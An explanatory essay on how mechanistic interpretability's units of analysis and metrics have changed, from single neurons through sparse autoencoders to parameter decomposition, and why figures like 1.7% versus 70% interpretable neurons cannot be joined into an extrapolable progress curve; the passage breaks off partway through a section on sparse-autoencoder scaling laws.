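# Changing methods in interpretability and whether progress curves can be extrapolated

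## Units of analysis, metrics and what extrapolation requires

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from data, work by studying their internal parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Since 2020 researchers have changed their minds several times about which parts to study, and each change brought new metrics. Whether anyone can combine the resulting scores into a progress curve, and extend it to predict when people will fully understand a language model, depends on what those scores measure.

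A neuron is the smallest working part of a network. It takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. With inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −0.2, the sum is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. ReLU, a common choice of function, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so this neuron's output, called its activation, is 0.4. A layer is a set of neurons that take the same inputs, and its activations form a list with one number per neuron. Some interpretability methods split up activations, which change with the input, and others split up weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

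A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. In a language model, "neuron" usually means a unit inside the MLP. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 239,616 of them, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

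Reverse-engineering a neural network means working back from its trained weights to a description of what they do. Sharkey and colleagues divide the job into three steps: break the network into simpler parts, propose what each part does and how the parts interact, then test the proposals. Researchers choose the unit of analysis in the first step, and the later steps depend on that choice. If they choose the parts badly, they probably can't explain them well, however much effort they put in.

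### Why researchers looked past the neuron

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed taking single neurons seriously and spending thousands of hours on them if necessary. They worked mainly on InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found neurons that respond to curves, dog heads and other things a person can name. They also described neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these share some subtle property, the group used feature visualisation, which generates images that excite a neuron as strongly as possible. The images contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a common factor. The group called such a neuron polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

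Reverse engineering a network depends on reading its connections, and polysemanticity makes them harder to read. Olah and colleagues noted that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider one by one.

The same group suggested why such neurons form. One layer of InceptionV1 contains a clean car detector that responds to wheels below and windows above. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Cars and dogs seldom appear together, so later layers can still tell them apart, and the network needs one fewer neuron. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. In a simplified example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread. Three neurons form only three pairs,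 so pairs can represent no more concepts than single neurons could, but 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a general hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap slightly. Tiny networks were trained to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover them. When all five features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more than two, and eventually all five. Five directions spread evenly around a circle lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 of full strength along each neighbouring direction. Rare features are seldom active together, however,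 and a function such as ReLU can filter out much of this interference.

This shows that superposition can happen, but not how much of it occurs inside a large model. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what to generalise from toy models to real networks. In their 2026 survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues still classed superposition in language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons alone do not establish superposition, because they can arise in other ways.

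One of those other ways requires cross-entropy loss, the score that language-model training reduces. For one token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, 0.25 gives 1.39, and 1 gives 0. The loss on a text is the average over its tokens.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) uses this to work out a case with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four situations, A to D, occur equally often, and each has its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model is right whenever A occurs and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower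 loss even though nothing is in superposition. The group had tried to train language models without superposition, hoping to get monosemantic neurons. They concluded from experiments and from this argument that the approach could not work, and then turned to taking models apart after training.

### The order of the units

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons using sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild a layer's activations from a few active entries in a large learned dictionary. These entries are called latents or features. The dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 entries.

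A latent usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, which makes it hard to follow a computation through the layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, therefore trained a sparse dictionary, which they called a transcoder, to imitate the whole step from an MLP's input to its output. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic linked transcoder latents into attribution graphs, which show, for one input, which units influenced other units and the output.

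*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) raises another objection to dictionaries and transcoders. They stand in for the network but have a different mathematical form, so it is hard to relate what they find to the parameters that do the computing. The paper instead splits the network's weight matrices into simple pieces called parameter subcomponents. Its method follows Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition and Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, and is the first of the three to be applied to a full language model, though a small one with 67 million parameters.

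Meanwhile, researchers returned to the neuron as a unit of analysis. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits of neurons can be as small and as faithful as circuits of dictionary latents. A circuit here is a subset of a network's units, with the connections between them, that accounts for some behaviour. In October, Shabalin and Piotrowski found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many transcoder latents closely match a single neuron. None of these shifts replaced the earlier units, and researchers worked on dictionaries, weights and neurons in parallel through 2026.

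### What the metrics count

Reconstruction error is the distance between an activation and its rebuilt version. If a layer's two neurons have activations (3, 4) and a dictionary returns (3, 3), the squared error is 0² + 1² = 1. Researchers usually divide the average squared error by the variance of the activations, which is their average squared distance from the mean. If the average squared error is 1 and the variance is 8, the dictionary leaves 12.5% of the variance unexplained. The figure is above 100% when the dictionary does worse than guessing the average every time. This happened to Shabalin and Piotrowski on Gemma 3 4B when they kept only the most active neurons and made no correction for the rest.

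An experiment can still include what the dictionary misses. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* follows a common practice of adding the leftover, here (0, 1), back into the running model as an error term. The model then gives exactly its original outputs, but the error term remains unexplained.

L0 is the average number of units active on one token. If three latents are active on one token and five on the next, L0 is 4. A lower L0 means sparser activity, so a person has fewer latents to look at on each token, but the total over a whole example can still be large. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses the dictionary with L0 closest to 100 at each layer of Gemma-2-2B. Over all layers and tokens of a single example, between about 10,700 and 31,100 latents may still contribute to the model's answer.

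Ablation means switching a unit off to see what changes. Suppose a neuron's activations over four inputs are 0, 0, 2 and 6. Zero ablation replaces the 6 with 0. Mean ablation replaces it with the average, 2, which keeps the model closer to its normal conditions. If the probability of the right token then drops from 0.8 to 0.5, the loss on that token rises from 0.22 to 0.69, so the neuron evidently mattered for that prediction.

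Faithfulness is how closely the parts named in an explanation reproduce the original model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues define it for a circuit *C* in a model *M* as

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m* is an average score on some task, *m*(*C*) is the score with everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, and *m*(∅) is the score with every unit ablated. Their task is subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", the score is the model's preference for "are" over "is", in the raw points that a model assigns before it converts them to probabilities. Say the full model prefers "are" by 4 points, the fully ablated model by 0.5, and the circuit alone by 3.3. Faithfulness is 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. A companion metric, completeness, runs the test backwards by ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. If a preference of 0.85 survives,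 completeness is 0.35 / 3.5 = 0.1. Perfect scores are 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

These ratios depend heavily on the floor. Barez and colleagues give a similar formula for the share of loss that a dictionary recovers, in which the floor can come from zero ablation, mean ablation or random noise. Suppose the original model's loss is 3.0 and rises to 3.2 when the dictionary's output replaces the real activations. If zero ablation raises the loss to 5.0, the dictionary recovers 90% of the loss. If mean ablation raises it only to 3.5, the same dictionary recovers 60%.

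The table sets out the units with the metrics that go with them.

| Approximate date | Unit | What the method divides | Typical metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Neuron | Activations, along the network's own units | Case-by-case judgement; later, the share of neurons that people or models can interpret |
| October 2023 | Dictionary latent | Activations of one layer | Reconstruction error, L0, interpretability ratings |
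| June 2024 | Transcoder latent | A layer's function, from input to output | L0, faithfulness, interpretability ratings |
| 2025 | Attribution graph | The model's computation on one input | Replacement score: the share of influence that runs through labelled units and not through error terms |
| 2025–2026 | Parameter subcomponent | Weights | Output error after ablation of the pieces an input does not need; number of pieces it does need |
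| January 2026 | Neuron, again | Activations, along the network's own units | Faithfulness and completeness at a given circuit size |

### When a curve can be extended

In 2020 Olah and colleagues wrote that interpretability had no consensus on its objects of study, its methods or how to evaluate results. In 2026 Barez and colleagues wrote that metrics were still incompatible, and gave this as a reason progress is hard to measure. A progress curve is a series of scores on one metric over time, model size or computing effort. Extending the curve past its last point means predicting scores that nobody has measured, which is reasonable only under three conditions.

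The metric has to keep the same meaning along the whole curve. Whether a unit is "monosemantic" or its opposite, "polysemantic", depends on how broadly a concept is defined. In an example from *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), a unit that responds to cats and dogs is monosemantic if the category is mammals and polysemantic if it is species. If graders accept broader categories, they will report progress even if the network hasn't changed. Automatic scores can also mislead. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that when standard scores flagged a neuron as polysemantic, about 57% of the input pairs that activated it shared a word form, as the two senses of "bank" do, rather than representing different concepts. The test set was built around words with several senses, so the share in ordinary text could be quite different. "Faithfulness" also has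 several meanings. One is the ratio used for circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues use "parameter-faithful" for pieces that add up to the original weights, and "mechanistically faithful" for a decomposition in which any set of pieces works as long as it includes the necessary ones.

Progress curves can be extrapolated only if what they measure stays comparable. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model in 2023, and Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters in 2024. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model smaller than any that Dunefsky and colleagues used. A later result is therefore not necessarily a more difficult one. The behaviour tested must also be comparable. Arora and colleagues reached near-perfect faithfulness and completeness with about 200 neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, but the task was verb agreement in short template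 sentences, which is a very small part of what the model can do.

The end point, 100% understood, needs a definition. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. That is a sensible aim, but it does not define a percentage. Counting the features found so far does not give a percentage either, because under superposition the total number of features exceeds the number of neurons by an unknown amount. The maximum score on an existing metric is a poor substitute, because a network can reach it without anyone having explained the network. Shabalin and Piotrowski note, for example, that a model's full MLPs, with nothing removed, have a replacement score of 1.0. Bricken and colleagues spent some time looking for a single number that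 would show whether their autoencoder was working and found none that satisfied them.

A curve that looked continuous can break when the unit of analysis, the scoring rule or the model under study changes. A new unit changes the denominator of a percentage. Seventy per cent is 358 of 512 neurons, but about 91,750 latents in the largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained on those same neurons. A new scoring rule can reverse a ranking even when the units and the model stay the same. After Shabalin and Piotrowski added a small trained correction to the most active neurons, the neurons did better than transcoders at preserving the model's predictions but still did worse on reconstruction error. A new model changes how much there is to explain, and sometimes what kind of thing needs explaining. For example, a dog-head detector in an image classifier has no obvious counterpart in a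 network trained on text.

All three changed between *Zoom In* and *Towards Monosemanticity*, so a line drawn from one to the other would have no clear meaning. Arora and colleagues made a more careful comparison, keeping the model and the benchmark fixed while they varied the unit. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output as the neuron baseline. Switching to the activations inside the MLP made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. They then replaced the procedure that selects units for the circuit, which closed the remaining gap with the dictionaries.

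## Neurons: how the share judged interpretable has changed

GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons in its MLPs. In 2023 Nick Cammarata, then a researcher at OpenAI, managed to interpret only 1.7% of them. In 2026 he estimated that about 70% have just one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The model did not change in between, so the difference must come from how researchers counted.

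### Quick inspection by people

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, wanted to know whether a different activation function would make neurons easier to read. The paper came out shortly before *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Elhage and Hume also led. The group trained pairs of language models, ranging from 1 layer to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. One model in each pair used GeLU, a smoothed version of ReLU. The other used a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

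$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

Here *x* is the list of numbers that a layer's neurons feed into the function. Softmax turns the list into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest numbers. The function leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). It therefore weakens a signal spread over many neurons much more than a signal in one neuron, which should make the network more likely to represent a concept with its own neuron.

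Some of the authors then graded 60 random neurons from each model without knowing which model a neuron came from. They looked at about 20 snippets of text on which each neuron fired strongly, and had one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. For example, a neuron counted as interpretable if 16 of 20 strong firings were on the word "apple", whatever the other four were. In the models with up to 40 layers, about 35% of the GeLU neurons and 60% of the SoLU neurons passed.

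A sample of 60 neurons has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, but the gap appeared at four model sizes and is probably real. In the 64-layer pair the shares were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues did not know why the gain had shrunk. They suggested that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a grader is less likely to recognise in two minutes.

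The graders also disagreed. Working from the same written instructions, one of the three passed only about 20% of the baseline GeLU neurons, while the other two passed about 40%. When they discussed it afterwards, the lower rate seemed to come from that grader being less willing to ignore weak activations.

On its own, SoLU made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller. The group removed this loss in performance by adding a normalisation step, which rescales the layer's activations to a standard size. The step also enlarges faint signals, including signals spread over many neurons, so the network may have gone on mixing concepts in small activations that the graders never saw. The group later added a note saying that further experiments had made them more pessimistic about the metric. They doubted that a single theme among a neuron's strongest activations is a good guide to whether the neuron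 has one meaning in general, at least once researchers start optimising for the metric.

### Scoring explanations by simulation

GPT-2 XL has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so inspecting them by hand is impractical. At two minutes each, it would take more than 10,000 hours. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) instead used GPT-4, the strongest model OpenAI then offered.

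GPT-4 first read excerpts of text marked with the neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short explanation, such as "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment" (quoted by The Decoder). It then used the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of text without the activations marked. The score is essentially the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and around 0 if they are unrelated.

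Two invented neurons illustrate what affects the score. The first responds only to films, and its real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 2 and 10. GPT-4 correctly predicts that the neuron responds to the last two tokens, which concern films, but not that it responds much less to one of them. Its predictions are 0, 0, 10 and 10, and their correlation with the real activations is 0.73. The second neuron responds equally to films and to courtrooms, with activations of 0, 0, 8 and 8. If the explanation mentions only films, GPT-4 predicts 0, 0, 10 and 0, and the correlation is 0.58. Having two meanings lowers the second neuron's score, but the first neuron has only one meaning and still scores well below 1. A low score can therefore result from the neuron, the explanation or the simulation.

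OpenAI's summary of the study, published under the same title, reports that over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had explanations scoring at least 0.8. The 1.7% figure is about 5,200 neurons, so it must use a lower cutoff, apparently 0.7. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* is consistent with this, describing 1.7% as the project's result by its most generous measure. Lowering the cutoff by 0.1 therefore raised the count roughly fivefold, with the same model and the same explanations. The invented film neuron would pass only at the lower cutoff.

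OpenAI left open the possibility that the remaining neurons were meaningful. It said that GPT-4 still gave worse explanations than people did, and that average scores rose as the explaining model became more capable. Scores also improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanations based on how the neurons responded to them. Some neurons might represent a single concept that people have no word for, and others might do something too complicated to describe briefly. This suggests that 1.7% underestimates the share of neurons a better explainer could have described.

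In another respect it may have been too high. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same explanations in two ways. The observational test checked whether a neuron fires on the inputs that its explanation describes. The intervention test replaced a neuron's activation with the value it takes on a different input. If the neuron represents years, for example, this should change how the model handles years. The explanations did badly even among the top 0.6% of neurons (about 1,800). One likely cause is that the explanations were too broad. GPT-4 might write "films", say, for a neuron that fires only on sequels. Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao in their 2023 paper with first noticing this problem.

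OpenAI's score also covers only what makes a neuron fire, not the effect of its firing. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or adding one to a count of sentences. The same explanation would score equally well in both cases.

### Cammarata's re-measurement

The 2023 project began with Cammarata's idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons. On 15 October 2026, by then at the American interpretability company Goodfire, he published the essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". His main claim is that he and most of the field had misread the evidence for networks packing unrelated concepts together.

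The figure for GPT-2 XL comes from a random sample of 500 neurons, which Cammarata examined with the help of current AI tools. About 350 of them had one main meaning. The usual margin of error for such a share is

$$2\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.041$$

or about 4 percentage points, so the same judgements applied to the whole network would probably give between 66% and 74%. That is roughly 203,000 to 227,000 neurons. If the true share were 1.7%, a sample of 500 would contain eight or nine. Cammarata clearly didn't just draw a lucky sample. But the 4 points cover only the choice of neurons, and say nothing about whether another person would have judged those neurons in the same way. The graders in 2022 were much further apart than 4 points.

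The other headline figure comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. In passages of the essay quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz on the blog thezvi, Cammarata says about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative ends of a neuron's activity) have a single main job, though many of these also have minor related uses. About 7% do two related jobs, and he cannot yet explain the remaining 2–4%. ReLU never gives a negative output, but in many recent models, including Qwen3, a neuron's output is the product of two numbers and can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron may do one thing at one end and something else at the other.

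Counting poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations) instead of whole neurons raises the percentage judged interpretable. Suppose a neuron activates positively on legal language and negatively on recipes. It counts as two successes by poles, but could count as one failure by neurons because the two topics are unrelated. The percentage is lower by neurons even if the two poles are allowed to differ. If 90% of poles respond to a single topic, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then both poles do so in 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of neurons.

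### Recursive generalization and the V shape

Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing comes to respond to related things, and then to things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined two unrelated things, as it would under superposition, but under recursive generalization they share a neuron because the network has learned a similarity between them.

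He gives a similar account of a neuron in a frontier language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. The web addresses were in Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits, and when he decoded them he found "pr" words. Translating the Bengali also led back to "pr".

The best-known case is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which Cammarata and others used in *Zoom In* as an example of a neuron that mixes cats with cars. Cammarata now says it detects a V shape, which appears in both a cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics, a pool table's corner and a bullet train's nose also excite the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. It does not fire for a dobermann's face, according to Hindustan Times. Cammarata says he spotted the pattern in about five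 seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model. He reports more than a hundred other neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

Elhage and colleagues had allowed for this kind of explanation in 2022, when they wrote that they could not rule out some deep commonality between a cat's paw and the front of a car. They thought it simpler, though, to suppose that the network had grouped unrelated features. A V shape is a plausible commonality for faces and car fronts, but it is less clear how it would explain why 4e:55 also responds to cat legs.

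The new reading is more than a clever label because it correctly predicts how the neuron responds to things that are neither cats nor cars. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account of the essay, shows why this matters by inventing a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin. Italy produces all of them, and that might be the real explanation, but an ingenious person can find something in common between almost any six objects. To test the explanation, a researcher would have to check that the neuron responds to other Italian products and not to red sports cars from other countries. A share such as 70% is more meaningful if the explanations behind it were tested this way than if someone only had to find a description that fitted the examples on the screen.

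Cammarata also thinks that whether a neuron is "monosemantic" may be the wrong question. He used to think of neurons as nouns, such as a car or a curve, and now thinks of them more as control flow, the part of a program that determines which instructions run next. On this view, the useful description of a neuron is what it lets through and keeps out. This makes the percentages harder to interpret, because the audits are still reported as counts of neurons or poles with one main meaning or job.

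### Objections and replies

Reactions to the essay varied widely. Mowshowitz quotes Evžen Wybitul, who saw people at OpenAI outside interpretability greet it as a historic event while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, called it fine. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting. But IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he did not think it significantly changed the big picture and that he found Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning too loose. Several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him.

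Most of this dispute is about where one meaning ends and another begins. A strict grader could say that the "iy" neuron has two meanings, a pair of letters and a phrase. Cammarata anticipates this objection in the essay, arguing that two or three meanings in the same neuron belong together because the network treats them as similar. He also argues that calling a neuron polysemantic often means that nobody has found a good explanation yet. He lists bad tools, bad explanations, poor learning by the network, recursive generalization and superposition as possible reasons a neuron seems polysemantic.

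This argument has some merit, and the V shape is a good example. But it is hard to refute, because anyone who fails to find a unifying concept may not have looked hard enough. Cammarata made sense of the "pr" neuron by continuing to look. A fair count needs the same limits for every neuron on how long people may look and how broad the concept may be. It would also help to know how often people find a convincing "main meaning" for examples drawn from several unrelated neurons. If they do so half the time, 70% is much less impressive.

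Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that 4e:55 still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. This seems right, and it narrows the disagreement. Both sides can now accept that the neuron responds to cats and cars for a visual reason, but they can still differ over whether to call that one meaning. Knowing about the V shape helps someone predict when the neuron will fire, but much of the ambiguity remains for someone reading the next layer and wondering whether the signal means "cat" or "car".

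Nanda's other worry does not depend on definitions. He told Hindustan Times that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does, but will find it hard to guarantee a complete picture. The newspaper gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when it fires together with a neuron for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. The example is deliberately silly, but a neuron with a main job can also have others. Cammarata's own figure allows for small offshoots, and Mowshowitz describes the claim as allowing for some use of low-level activations too. Those activations made the 2022 group lose confidence in its metric. Researchers can perhaps ignore them when describing what a neuron usually contributes, but not when trying to rule out a rare and dangerous behaviour.

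Labels for single neurons also don't show how the neurons work together, an objection that Head Topics reports too. Researchers can study this, and Arora and colleagues have traced circuits made of neurons. Cammarata expects the connections to help. He compares interpretability to a crossword, in which every answer restricts the ones that cross it, and thinks that mapping a whole network may be easier than explaining only the parts people care about. "Deception", for instance, could turn out to consist of many finer pieces that nobody would know to look for in advance. If he is right, progress should speed up as more of the network is mapped. This is still a prediction, and the share of neurons labelled can't confirm it, because it doesn't measure whether each new label was easier or harder to find than the last. Cammarata himself calls it highly speculative that studying a network's own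 mechanisms might be most of what the field needs.

The effect of model size is unsettled too. OpenAI's method worked worse on larger models in 2023, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. Cammarata says that bigger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, and that he found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. These findings may be compatible, because a stronger model with more time could find meanings that GPT-4 in 2023, or a person with two minutes, might well have missed. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron for the sense of righteousness that comes when a bargain works out better than the expensive alternative. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and has promised a technical companion paper covering the larger models in more detail.

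### What changed between 1.7% and 70%

| Year | Model | Who or what judged | Rule | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GeLU models, 1 to 40 layers | Authors, 1–2 minutes per neuron | One rule or category explains at least 80% of the strongest firings | About 35% |
| 2022 | SoLU models, 1 to 40 layers | Same | Same | About 60% |
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | GPT-4 | Simulation score of at least 0.8 | About 0.3% |
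| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | GPT-4 | The most generous measure, apparently a score of 0.7 | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL, 500 neurons | Cammarata with current AI tools | The neuron has one main meaning | About 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Preliminary audit | The pole has one main job, with small related offshoots allowed | About 90% |

The shares of neurons judged interpretable in models with ordinary activation functions are, in chronological order, 35%, 1.7%, 70% and 90%. The drop between 2022 and 2023 came from replacing a lenient human judgement with a demanding automatic one, not from language models becoming harder to understand. Some of the later rise probably came from going back to human judgement.

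The two GPT-2 XL figures measure different things, so a straight line through them, which rises about 68 points in 41 months and reaches 100% in the spring of 2028, doesn't track a single quantity. The 2023 figure is the share of neurons for which GPT-4 wrote an explanation good enough to predict activations token by token. The 2026 figure is the share that have one main meaning in Cammarata's judgement. A neuron could easily pass the 2026 test and fail the 2023 one, as the invented film neuron does at a cutoff of 0.8. Mowshowitz, who thinks the essay is a solid contribution, objects to reading the figures as a like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%, and the same objection applies to 70%.

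At least three things changed for GPT-2 XL: the explainer, the scoring method, and the score needed to count as interpretable. The published numbers isolate only the effect of that cutoff, and only within the 2023 study, where changing it moved the share from about 0.3% to 1.7%. Better explanations probably account for part of the rise to 70%, since OpenAI found that better explainers get better scores, but how large a part is unknown.

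A fairly simple test could separate the effect of better explanations from that of the changed rule. Researchers could run Cammarata's new explanations of the 500 neurons from 2026 through the 2023 simulation and keep the old cutoff. If 20% passed, for example, better explanations would account for the rise from 1.7% to 20%, and the changed rule for the rise from 20% to 70%. People who had not seen the results could also judge the same neurons by the 2026 rule, which would show how much the 70% figure depends on who is judging.

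The step from 70% to 90% is harder to interpret because both the model and the unit changed. Qwen3-32B is much newer and larger than GPT-2 XL, and the 90% figure counts poles, while the 70% figure counts whole neurons. Newer models may really be cleaner, as Cammarata believes. Counting whole neurons in Qwen3-32B by the rule he used for GPT-2 XL would test that directly.

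## Sparse dictionaries: scaling studies and their limits

The share of neurons that count as interpretable depends heavily on who judges them. Researchers can instead measure sparse autoencoders by reconstruction error, which a computer calculates the same way every time. They can also train dictionaries of many sizes on one layer of one model, changing little else. The curves they have fitted to the results are the closest thing interpretability has to a true progress curve.

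### How a sparse autoencoder works

Most dictionaries for large models describe the residual stream, a list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token and that every layer adds to. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a version with two equations:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

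Here *x* is the list of activations, *x̂* is the rebuilt list and *b* is a learned offset. The encoder, *W*<sub>enc</sub>, gives every latent a score. TopK keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is *k*. The decoder, *W*<sub>dec</sub>, holds one direction for each latent. It multiplies each direction by that latent's activation and sums the results. Training adjusts both matrices to minimize the squared distance between *x* and *x̂*.

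Suppose *x* has two entries, the offset is zero, and the dictionary has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder uses the same directions, the activation (2, 3) gives scores of 2, 3 and 3.6. With *k* = 1, only the third latent stays active, and the decoder returns 3.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.16, 2.88), for a squared error of 0.04. Without the third latent, the best single choice would be (0, 3), with an error of 4. The first two latents together could reconstruct the activation exactly, but then a person would have two latents to interpret on that token. Error therefore falls when the dictionary grows or when more latents are active, so a reported error is hard to interpret without its L0.

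Earlier autoencoders, including those of Bricken and colleagues, used ReLU where Gao and colleagues used TopK. Their training loss included a penalty, equal to a constant λ times the sum of the activations, to keep most latents at zero. The penalty also shrinks activations that ought to be large. For a single latent whose true strength is 5, training minimises (5 − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is smallest at *f* = 5 − λ/2, or 4.5 when λ = 1. TopK avoids this shrinkage because it needs no penalty.

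### Why dictionaries displaced neurons

By late 2023, single neurons looked like a poor unit of analysis, because attempts to train more interpretable neurons and to explain existing ones automatically had been disappointing. A sparse dictionary could have far more entries than the layer had neurons, as the superposition hypothesis seemed to require, and researchers did not have to list the concepts in advance. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues reported interpretable latents in small language models that year. The main doubt was whether the method would work on large models.

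Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied sparse dictionary learning to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They found latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in computer code and many other concepts. Some of these latents responded to the same concept in different languages and in images. Turning up a latent changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. When they raised the bridge latent to ten times its usual maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge.

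They also checked whether the dictionary had just rediscovered neurons. For 82% of a random sample of latents, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. Claude 3 Opus then wrote explanations for 100 random latents and 100 random neurons and used the explanations to predict activations. Its predictions were significantly better for the latents on average. This shows that the latents were easier for a 2024 model to explain, but not that the neurons had no explanation, a claim Cammarata has since disputed.

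### The fitted curves

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Sonnet's middle layer. In earlier, smaller runs, the training loss fell approximately as a power law in compute, meaning that each doubling of compute cut the loss by about the same proportion. They used this trend to plan the largest run, so a modest extrapolation was useful. But they did not publish the coefficients, and their loss combines reconstruction error with the sparsity penalty. They called the loss a proxy and said it was unclear whether the scaling laws captured what they really cared about.

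Gao and colleagues did publish a formula. They trained TopK autoencoders on a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and fitted the error as a function of the number of latents, *n*, and the number active, *k*:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

with α = −0.50, β<sub>k</sub> = 0.26, β<sub>n</sub> = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. *L* is the share of the variance left unexplained. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't contain *n* at all, and is the irreducible loss, or floor.

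With 32 active latents, ln *k* is 3.466 and the formula becomes

$$L(n,32) \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.199$$

| Latents | Shrinking part | Floor | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.419 |
| 1.05 million | 0.157 | 0.199 | 0.356 |
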